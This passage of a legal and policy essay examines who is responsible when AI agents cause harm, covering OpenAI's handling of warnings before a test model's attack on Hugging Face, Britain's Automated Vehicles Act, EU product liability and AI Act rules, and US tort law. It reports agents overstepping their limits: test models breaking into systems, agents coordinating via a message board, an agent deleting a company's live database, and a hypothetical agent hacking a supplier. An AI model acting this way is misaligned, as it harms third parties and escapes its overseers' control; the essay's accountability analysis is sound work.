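Anthropic's verdict on the models is still useful, because a model that stopped when it found signs of a real system would provide a second safeguard if the first one failed. But retraining the model is a job for its developers, while a misconfigured test is the responsibility of whoever sets up and inspects the environment. An alignment assessment can be correct about the model and still leave no one responsible for the test. The models' instructions were also false, which matters when assigning responsibility. If a company hired a burglar to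 test a mock-up of a bank and sent him to a real branch by mistake, most people would want to know who gave him the wrong address before discussing how carefully he had checked the building.

### Whether OpenAI could answer as one agent

Pettit requires a responsible agent to be able to judge its options, and OpenAI seems not to have met this condition on 7 July, when the tests resumed. The directors in List and Pettit's example at least voted on every reason, whereas the leaders handling the incident at OpenAI never learned of some of the reasons against resuming. One could say that individual employees knew about the message board without the company knowing.

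Scattered knowledge should not excuse a company, because a company decides what its employees must report and to whom, and so controls much of what it knows. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by keeping its teams apart, which is the kind of loophole Pettit warned about. OpenAI is therefore answerable for how it handled warnings, even if nobody who approved the restart had heard them all. The New York Times report, if correct, strengthens this conclusion.

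OpenAI also acted as a single agent once its management understood the problem. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, a decision that bound every team. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announces further commitments on behalf of the whole company, including stricter alignment requirements and more isolated test environments.

Pettit's claim still holds, but it settles less about prevention than about blame. When OpenAI as a company has the duty to contain its models, the duty has an owner, and the test of completeness appears to be met. The duty had an owner in May too, yet the warning led to no action. A company can fulfil such a duty only through people with particular jobs, so the question of who must act comes up again among its teams.

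The refund firms could not easily answer that question because nobody had authority over all four, whereas OpenAI's executives had authority over everyone who saw the warnings. In May, they could have told one person to collect reports of agents exceeding their limits and given that person the power to stop a test.

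## How Britain's Automated Vehicles Act names a responsible company in advance

When no executive has authority over all the companies involved, a legislature can require one of them to accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, a vehicle can be legally recognised as self-driving only if a company takes continuing responsibility for how it drives. Most of the scheme is not yet in force.

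### From the driver to a named company

British traffic law mostly holds drivers responsible for offences, and people injured in crashes usually claim against the driver. This works badly when software controls the car, because the person in the driving seat may have done nothing wrong, or the seat may be empty.

*Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, proposed a new set of roles. The Commissions wrote that the driver could no longer be "the principal focus of accountability", as quoted in Autocar's *Law commissions outline legal proposals for self-driving cars*. Only the software can perform some of a driver's duties, such as steering, and only a person can perform others, such as fastening a child's seat belt. Asking who was "driving" would therefore not have been enough, so the Commissions separated the two groups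 of duties. They also proposed changing the purpose of the official response. If a car drove in a way that would be criminal for a human, a regulator would work with the responsible company to prevent a repetition, according to SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project*.

Under the Act, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. Tesla's Autopilot does not meet this standard, and neither would a test car that relied on an attentive operator, as Uber's did in Tempe. The driver of such a car keeps the ordinary legal duties. If a car does meet the standard, its authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances it can drive itself, a choice Tesla had left to its customers.

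### The three roles

| Role | Continuing job | Consequences of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Keep the vehicle able to drive itself safely and legally | Orders to make changes or compensate people, financial penalties, loss of the authorisation |
| Licensed operator, for vehicles with no user in charge | Detect and respond to problems during a journey | The same orders and penalties, loss of the licence |
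| User-in-charge | Take over when the car demands it and carry out a driver's other duties | Prosecution as a driver |

The authorised self-driving entity is the company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. It can be the manufacturer, the software designer or a joint venture between them, so a developer or an integrator could take the role. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job, and it will be listed in a public register.

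The entity is responsible for what the Act calls traffic infractions, meaning anything the car does that would be an offence if a person were in control. If a car runs a red light, the transport minister does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The minister can fine the entity, or order it to make similar infractions less likely or to compensate other road users. Regulations can base the maximum fine on the turnover of connected companies as well as the entity's own, so a large group would gain little by putting forward a small subsidiary. The minister can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion while investigating. Ordering a software change is an ordinary enforcement measure under the Act, whereas the Miami judgment against Tesla included no such order.

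Vehicles that will travel with nobody in a position to take control need a licensed operator as well as an entity, although one company can be both. The operator's work includes maintaining the vehicle and dealing with breakdowns, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. The entity avoids sanctions for an infraction only if the operator's breach of its own requirements was the sole cause.

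The user-in-charge is a person in the car who could take control but is not doing so. She is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. She must still have insurance, check the load and make sure children wear seat belts. She commits an offence if she lets the car drive itself when it is obviously in a dangerous state. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

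### What happens at a handover

A car may ask the user-in-charge to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. Regulations must aim to ensure that it works like this:

1. The car signals the demand in a way that any lawful user can perceive, including users with disabilities.
2. It continues to drive safely for long enough that the user can prepare and take control.
3. It gives a second warning when that time runs out.
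4. If the user has still not taken over, it deals with the situation safely.

The user's immunity lasts until the time runs out. After that, she can be guilty of a driving offence unless it results from the car's failure at the fourth step. She also has some protection once she is driving. If the car hands her control as it enters a bend too fast and she crosses the centre line, she is not guilty unless a careful and competent driver could have done better. The company remains responsible for what its system did before the handover.

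The Law Commissions also considered events for which the car gives no alert, such as a burst tyre or an approaching ambulance. They concluded that users should not have to respond to such events unless the car issues a transition demand. The entity must therefore ensure that the car either handles them itself or issues a demand in time.

The Act does not fix the length of the transition period, and a period long enough for someone reading a book may be too short for someone asleep. A user who claims immunity must also prove that she was a user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. To do so, she would probably need the car's data, which the company is likely to hold.

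### The insurer pays first

Compensation depends on an earlier statute, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim whether or not anyone was at fault. Suppose a pedestrian suffers losses of £400,000, and a court would reduce her damages by a quarter because she stepped out carelessly. The insurer owes her £300,000, and can then try to recover this money from anyone else who was liable to her, such as the maker of a defective sensor.

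The insurer must pay her even if the car's owner ignored a safety-critical software update. The insurer can recover the money from the owner if the policy allows. The policy can also exclude cover for the owner's own injuries.

The legal scholar James Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, explains why Parliament did not leave victims to sue the manufacturer. Victims might struggle to identify the responsible company within a corporate group, or to enforce a judgment abroad, and product liability claims in Britain are expensive and seldom succeed. But an insurer trying to recover its payout from the company faces most of the same obstacles, because it has to show that the company was liable to the victim. It is also unclear whether software counts as a "product" under the main consumer protection statute. Goudkamp expects insurers to claim mostly against the drivers of other vehicles,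 because those drivers have British insurers.

The rule therefore protects victims better than it encourages prevention. If insurers cannot recover the money, British motorists pay through their premiums for a crash that an overseas software company could have prevented. Insurers can charge more to cover models that crash often, which gives buyers a reason to avoid them, but this gives the company a weaker incentive than having to pay directly. Much of the pressure on the entity will have to come from the regulator.

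Goudkamp also objects that victims' rights depend on luck, because a pedestrian hit by a conventional car must still prove that the driver was at fault. He predicts disputes about who was driving during a handover, especially if the injured person was in the driving seat. The 2024 Act should reduce these disputes, because each authorisation must specify how the user switches the self-driving feature on and off, and a car will count as driving itself whenever the feature is on.

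### Inspectors and the duty to disclose

The Act creates inspectors to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. They can report facts from which a reader could infer blame, but cannot give an opinion on it. They can demand information from anyone, including a supplier that has no role under the Act, and can interview a witness before the police do.

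Unlike the NTSB, which is independent of the regulators it criticises, the British inspectors are civil servants who report to the transport minister. The same minister appoints them and authorises the vehicles, so they could find it awkward to conclude that a poor authorisation decision contributed to a crash. The Act allows, but does not require, regulations on how inspectors follow up their recommendations. Without such regulations, a recommendation to a supplier could go unanswered for years, as the NTSB's recommendation to Tesla did.

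A separate regulatory process can lead to sanctions. Regulations may require entities and operators to share safety information with public authorities, insurers and manufacturers. A company commits a crime if it withholds required safety information from the minister or provides false information, unless it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Senior managers who consent to the offence are also guilty.

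Companies may also have to nominate an individual who is responsible for this information and can face prosecution if it is false. This assigns responsibility within the company, which would have been useful at OpenAI. But that person is responsible for what the company tells the minister, and need not have the power to take a dangerous car off the road.

### What is in force

In June 2026, the provisions on authorisation, operators, users' immunity and inspectors were not yet in force. The government had asked for evidence on the detailed rules in December 2025, and the call for evidence closed in March 2026 (Welsh Government, 2025). No vehicle can be authorised until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The statement was still a draft in September 2026. ITS UK, a transport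 technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government aims to implement the whole Act by 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*.

The Act's rules on automated passenger services have moved faster than the rest. Since May 2026, ministers have been able to issue permits for these services, usually with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. The services could therefore begin before any company had become an authorised entity. The power to fine permit holders for breaking permit conditions was not in force a month later.

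### Completeness, fairness and effectiveness

The scheme does well on completeness. An authorised vehicle must have a responsible entity at all times, and that responsibility is general, so it can cover safety tasks nobody thought of when the minister granted the authorisation. If the entity goes out of business, the minister can withdraw the authorisation, and car owners could lose a feature they had paid for. The scheme also covers only vehicles that pass the self-driving test, so it would not have resolved the dispute over Autopilot.

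Fairness is less certain, because the entity may not control its suppliers. A car can depend on another company's sensors, maps or mobile network, and the Act gives the entity no authority over them. It would have to obtain that authority by contract, for example by insisting on prompt warnings of faults. A large carmaker can probably do so, while a small software firm may have to accept whatever terms a major sensor manufacturer offers. Parliament has helped in one case by letting ministers require road authorities to supply digital information about speed limits and road closures, which no carmaker could demand by itself.

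Small firms may also be unable to show good financial standing or pay for years of monitoring. They could form a joint venture or sell their software to a larger company that takes the role. These requirements limit competition, but a firm that could not afford to correct a dangerous fault would be a poor choice of entity. It also helps that the role is voluntary. Unlike the payment service in the refund case, a company that wants to sell a self-driving car in Britain has little to gain by waiting for another firm to take the role, because the car cannot be authorised without an entity.

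Nobody can yet measure how effective the Act is. It gives the minister the power to order a change, which the NTSB lacked. NHTSA had a similar power over Tesla but was slow to use it. The British minister can act on a single infraction, which should make delay harder to justify, but the Act still lets the minister decide whether to act.

### Could the scheme cover software agents?

Parliament could attach conditions to self-driving cars because the state already controlled access to the roads. Road law also gives regulators a standard, such as whether a careful driver would have stopped at the light, and the minister can authorise a type of car for specified roads. A software firm needs no comparable permission to release an agent, and no equivalent code covers an agent that both issues refunds and edits a database. A shop can also change what its agent does by connecting it to a new tool.

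The insurance rule would transfer even less easily. Motor insurance has been compulsory in Britain since 1930, so the 2018 Act could build on policies that drivers already had to buy. The rule covers death, injury and damage to property, but not purely financial loss. It would therefore exclude double refunds and most of what the car-rental businesses lost when PocketOS's database disappeared.

Naming a responsible company could still work where an organization already controls access. A health regulator could require a named entity for any agent that orders drugs. In ordinary commerce, a payment service could refuse an agent access until a company had registered as responsible for it. In the refund case, that company would probably be the integrator, which would then have to prevent duplicate refunds even if nobody had mentioned them when it registered. But the payment service would lose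 business by turning agents away, and a competitor might accept them without requiring registration.

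## How European Union law divides liability along the supply chain

European Union law makes several companies in a supply chain liable for the same harm and lets the injured person choose which of them to claim from, whereas Britain's scheme depends on one company agreeing in advance to take responsibility for a car. The main law is the new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. It imposes strict liability, though the injured person must still show that a product was defective and caused the damage. A second law, the AI Act, gives companies duties that apply before any harm occurs.

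### Software and its manufacturers

The directive settles an old dispute by treating software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on a supplier's servers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

| Party | When it is liable |
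|---|---|
| Integrator | Its product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component that it built in or approved |
| Developer | Its model is a defective component and makes the finished product defective |
| Deployer | Only if it also counts as a manufacturer, for example because it built the agent for its own use or sells it under its own name |
| Infrastructure provider | Its service is a defective component that the product needs in order to work |
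| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Distributor | It fails to name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a request |

The fourth row could cover companies that the AI Act largely misses. The directive does not apply to services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. The refund agent cannot issue refunds without the payment service, so the service would probably be a component if the integrator had built in the connection. But a manufacturer does not approve a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. If the shop itself had connected the payment service through an open standard, the integrator would not be liable for the service's defects.

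A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A thin risk assessment can make more modifications count as substantial, but it gives the original manufacturer little protection, because a court deciding whether the original product was defective must consider how people could be expected to use it and what they would connect to it.

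### Defects, updates and evidence

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the European Parliament and Council give the example of someone who loses concentration while using a machine. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A carmaker in Tesla's position would therefore find it harder to argue that choosing a suitable road was the driver's job.

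The directive also covers the machines that worried Matthias. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This rule decides who pays without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. One defence could reopen part of the gap, because a manufacturer escapes liability if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. But the manufacturer has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it controls the product.

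A manufacturer retains control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. During that time, it is liable for defects that its updates introduce and for harm that results from missing security updates. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, so a manufacturer can weigh the cost of providing them against the cost of compensating for the resulting harm. An improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a company does not lose its case merely by repairing its product quickly after an incident.

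Victims of a software failure rarely have the records they need to prove a defect. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, and it can ask for the claimant's evidence in return. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

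- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and need not explain how an AI system works internally. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

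These disclosure rules apply only between the parties to the case. National law governs what anyone else must disclose, so a victim who sues only the integrator may not get the infrastructure provider's logs, which is a reason to sue both.

### Who pays the victim and who bears the loss

In an invented example, a company sells a household agent that controls the heating. A small software firm wrote the component that reads the boiler's temperature. The component gives a false reading, the agent keeps heating, and a fire does €60,000 of damage to a family's home. The defective component makes the whole product defective, so both firms are liable.

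Their liability is joint and several, so the family can claim the whole €60,000 from either firm. The firm that pays then has a right of recourse against the other, but the directive leaves the size of each share to national law. A court might, for example, assign 25 per cent to the seller and 75 per cent to the component maker.

| Situation | Family receives | Seller bears | Component maker bears |
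|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms can pay | €60,000 | €15,000 | €45,000 |
| The component maker is bankrupt and has no assets | €60,000 | €60,000 | €0 |
| The seller has waived recourse, and the family claims from the seller | €60,000 | €60,000 | €0 |
| The seller has waived recourse, and the family claims from the component maker | €60,000 | €15,000 | €45,000 |

Under proportionate liability, the family in the second row would receive only €15,000. Joint and several liability moves the risk that the supplier goes bankrupt from the family to the seller, which chose the supplier and could have checked its finances or asked it to buy insurance.

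The last two rows show the exception for small software suppliers. A seller can agree by contract not to seek recourse against a software firm with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting its partner and linked companies. The European Parliament and Council wanted to encourage innovation by small firms, and pointed out that the seller is already liable for the whole product. But the waiver does not bind the family, so if they claim from the component maker, it must pay them in full and can then recover only the seller's share. To be fully protected, the component maker would also need the seller's promise to reimburse it. Families will usually claim from the company whose name is on the product.

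The waiver gives the seller a strong reason to test the component but leaves its maker with less reason to get it right, although the maker can probably correct an error most cheaply. Without the waiver, recourse is available, but a fixed share can again be too small to justify a worthwhile check.

Under joint and several liability, the manufacturer also owes the victim full compensation when someone outside the supply chain is partly at fault, though the victim's own fault can reduce the amount. If a European court found a car defective after a crash like the one in Key Largo, the victims beside the road could claim all their compensation from the carmaker, instead of the third that the Miami jury assigned to Tesla. The carmaker would then have to recover the driver's share under national law.

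### Twenty-seven national laws

Every member state must have national laws implementing the directive in force by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, and the old directive covers only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

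Many states seem likely to miss the deadline. Less than four months before it, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve others had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria had a ministry draft, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

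When a country is late in passing the law that implements a directive, victims there may have to rely on the old rules until it does, because a person normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

The national laws will also differ, even though the directive is meant to set a uniform standard. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) found that the German and Slovak drafts omitted the rule on waivers for small software suppliers. The German government thought that ordinary contract law already allowed these waivers. Finland's draft does not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany and at least eight other states keep that defence. Reed Smith says that Finland and Sweden also propose a less demanding test for helping claimants in complex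 cases, which courts may have to reconcile with the directive.

### The PocketOS deletion under the directive

Suppose an agent deleted a company's live database in the EU after the new rules took effect, as happened to PocketOS. Almost nobody affected could use them:

- PocketOS could not claim, because only natural persons can.
- A car-rental owner trading in her own name is a natural person, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.
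- A traveller who found no car waiting would have lost time and money, and a purely financial loss does not by itself create liability.

Railway recovered the data two days later, so there would have been little to compensate even if the data had been private. The directive does not automatically count lost data as a material loss if the victim can get it back at no cost.

The European Parliament and Council excluded compensation for data used even partly for work, to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The rule for objects is less strict. If a fire destroys a laptop that its owner uses for both work and private life, she can claim for the laptop but not for any files she used partly for work.

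The result changes if the agent deletes family photographs, as might have happened to the Cursor user who reported losing most of a separate drive. That user could claim against Anysphere as the manufacturer, and the liability cap in its terms of service would not apply, because a contract cannot limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Anthropic would be jointly liable if its model was a defective component. It could defend itself by showing that the fault lay in Anysphere's product design, for example in which commands ran without approval. Railway's position would be less clear, because a user's token connected it to the agent and software is hard to distinguish from a service. The owner of the photographs could also ask the court for the session log and Cursor's settings, the kind of evidence that never became public after the PocketOS deletion.

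The directive does not cover the refund case, both because the shop is a business and because it lost only money. It also does not help consumers who lose only money through an agent. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Victims of such losses can still rely on their contracts, which usually favour the supplier, or on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The directive is therefore much more useful to someone injured by a self-driving car than to the typical victim of an agent that edits databases or moves money.

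### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties rather than losses among companies, and its most detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications, assesses credit or assists a surgical robot. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops such a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. This is usually the integrator. Articles 25 and 26 cover the other parties in the supply chain.

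| Party | Duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Supplier of a component, tool or service | Agree in writing with the provider what information, technical access and help it will give |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and report if it becomes dangerous |
| Anyone who puts their name on the system, substantially modifies it or gives another system a high-risk purpose | Take over the provider's duties |
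| The original provider after such a change | Cooperate with the new provider and give it the necessary information and access |

The written agreement comes close to what the refund case lacked, because it would have required the integrator and the payment service to settle what each had to tell the other, in line with Collins's coordination duties. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, from this requirement. The larger limitation is that the requirement covers only high-risk uses. Issuing refunds and writing code are not high-risk, so neither the refund firms nor the companies in the PocketOS case would have needed such an agreement.

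The EU's AI Act does not yet require companies to have anyone oversee their high-risk systems. The duties for these systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, a victim may be able to claim compensation for a defective high-risk system that the Act does not yet require anyone to oversee.

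### Why fixed roles miss agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that companies have distinct roles. All three assumptions hold less well for agents, because agents choose their own steps, use outside tools and behave differently in different settings.

The paper opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models and oversight tools, performed much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A provider that had tested the agent only in Anthropic's offices would have underestimated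 the risk at the newspaper, and the newspaper had little basis for predicting how the system would respond to its journalists.

To close such gaps, the Act requires each provider to inform the next company in the chain. Gardhouse and colleagues think this does not solve the problem of many hands, because agents widen the differences in what each company knows. They also doubt that regulators who check only periodically can oversee systems that act continuously. Enforcement is divided between national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose AI.

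Roles can also change without anyone noticing. Suppose the shop tells its refund agent to read job applications and rank the candidates. The agent now has a high-risk purpose. Once the postponed rules apply, Article 25 would make the shop the agent's provider, even though the shop wrote no code and may never have heard of the rule. The shop would then have to assess risks and keep technical documentation, which a small shop could hardly do without the integrator's help. The integrator would have to help unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

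This is a reason to assign duties by control over particular functions, such as permissions or logs, as well as by fixed role. Fixed roles let companies learn their duties in advance. Assigning duties by control would fit agents better but could leave companies arguing after every failure about who controlled what.

### Four risk roles inside a company

For the most capable general-purpose models, EU rules also address how responsibility is divided within the developer. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its Commitment 8 concerns responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as serious cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A company that signs up must assign four responsibilities:

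- **Risk oversight** means supervising how the company manages these risks, and usually belongs to a committee of the board.
- **Risk ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It belongs to managers who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Risk support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking their work. It belongs to a senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
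- **Risk assurance** means giving the board an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate, and belongs to internal auditors or outside experts.

Separating the second and third roles is useful because the manager in charge of monitoring, unlike a head of research, has no release dates to meet and so has less reason to play down a warning.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment and gives companies a checklist. The report concentrates on the four roles as the area most in need of clarification. Two further measures require the company to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

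OpenAI signed the code in 2025, so it had already committed to these roles when its teams failed to connect the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. A head of research can be the formal owner of a risk without hearing that agents are using a message board. The measure on access to information addresses this failure more directly, but it works only if someone decides which reports must reach the risk owner. The four roles also apply only within the company, so they can determine who at OpenAI should respond to an incident, but not whether OpenAI or Hugging Face should search for exposed credentials.

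### The Commission's inquiry

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the attack ended. It can demand information and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. About three weeks later, the Commission asked several developers how they were complying. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, cites a report by the news service MLex that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among them.

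Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins during tests. In an official inquiry, investigators could ask what OpenAI kept out of METR's review. One difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, whereas the Hugging Face attack mostly involved an unreleased model. Jahangir reports that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

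### The withdrawn directive and the debate on reviving it

The Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier to sue for negligence when an AI system caused harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it to claim for any loss that national law compensates. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

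It would have helped PocketOS only a little. A coding agent is not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. PocketOS would still have had to prove fault, and some national laws, including Germany's, seldom compensate purely financial losses outside a contract. The rental businesses would have faced the same obstacles in claims against Anysphere or Railway.

The European Parliament debated AI rules on 22 October 2026, and the parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about liability. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal of the liability law "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back, Stanciuc reports. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger: if it explodes in someone's house, the manufacturer has to pay. She wants a new liability act that also covers the development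 and testing of AI.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, and accused the Socialists and Greens of "screaming for more regulation". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, had also said that month that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's own group, sees gaps in the law and has criticised the Act's enforcement.

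Van Sparrentak's charger is a weak example for her case, because under the Product Liability Directive the maker of an AI system that sets fire to a house will be liable much as a charger's maker is. Her point about testing is stronger, because the directive applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive even if OpenAI had already released the model, because Hugging Face is a company and lost control of professional data and systems. Opponents of a new law can fairly say that Europe should first see how the directive works, since no court has yet applied it. But the AI Act would not compensate Hugging Face either, because any fine that OpenAI paid would go to public funds. Hugging Face would still have to rely on national or American law to recover its costs.

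## United States liability laws and bills for AI agents

The United States has no federal equivalent of Europe's Product Liability Directive. Someone harmed by an AI agent in the United States relies mainly on tort law, which governs compensation for injuries and differs from state to state. By early December 2026, Congress had discussed several bills on AI liability but passed none.

### How a harm can leave no one liable

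The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

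Suppose a company asks its agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to copy them. The supplier could try four claims, and each might fail:

1. Under the hacking law, neither the company nor the agent's developer intended a break-in.
2. In negligence, both firms may have taken reasonable care.
3. In product liability, the supplier would have to prove a defect, and courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product at all, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) points out.
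4. An employer is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired them carefully. But an agent is not a legal person, so it commits no wrong for the company to answer for.

Lawyers disagree about the size of this gap. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes many scholars as technological exceptionalists, who assume that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary ideas of causation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that tort law was flexible enough for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he also asked Congress for new laws, and suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law and making both strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths linked to an AI cyber incident,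 as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

Tort law also has limits for purely financial losses, which courts in most states leave to contract law in product liability cases and often in negligence cases. The shop's claim over the refund agent would therefore depend mainly on its contract with the integrator.

### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

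AB 316 prevents a company from arguing that its agent's decision shields it from liability as an independent person's decision might. If someone borrows a ladder and deliberately hits a neighbour with it, the ladder's owner is not usually liable, because the borrower's decision comes between the loan and the injury. Without AB 316, a company might have made the same argument about its agent.

The person suing must still prove the rest of the claim, such as a lack of care or a defect. Defendants may also present evidence about causation and foreseeability, which could bring back much of the excluded argument. For example, a company that cannot argue that the agent acted by itself may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's actions. Courts will have to distinguish between these two arguments.

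AB 316 also does not specify how defendants should divide the loss, so California's general rules apply, and each defendant may argue that the others were at fault. In a negligence case, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, who has $100,000 in medical bills and $200,000 in damages for pain. A jury finds the developer 25 per cent at fault and the deployer, which is bankrupt, 75 per cent. The developer owes her all of the $100,000 but only $50,000 of the rest, so she receives half of her $300,000.

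Congress could still displace the California rule. A Senate draft from September 2026 would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### The administration's case for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Like the Tesla verdict, such lawsuits could give companies a financial reason to prevent harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*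 (2026) adds that lawsuits are one of the main near-term routes to redress because federal legislation is moving slowly.

Liability also spares the government from specifying precautions for a technology that changes every few months. But the argument assumes that the creators are liable, and Eastland found few precedents on who pays for an agent's conduct or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. This uncertainty weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions, as it did the integrator's.

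The administration has relied on more than private lawsuits. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", Roll Call reported. On 9 October, the president's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

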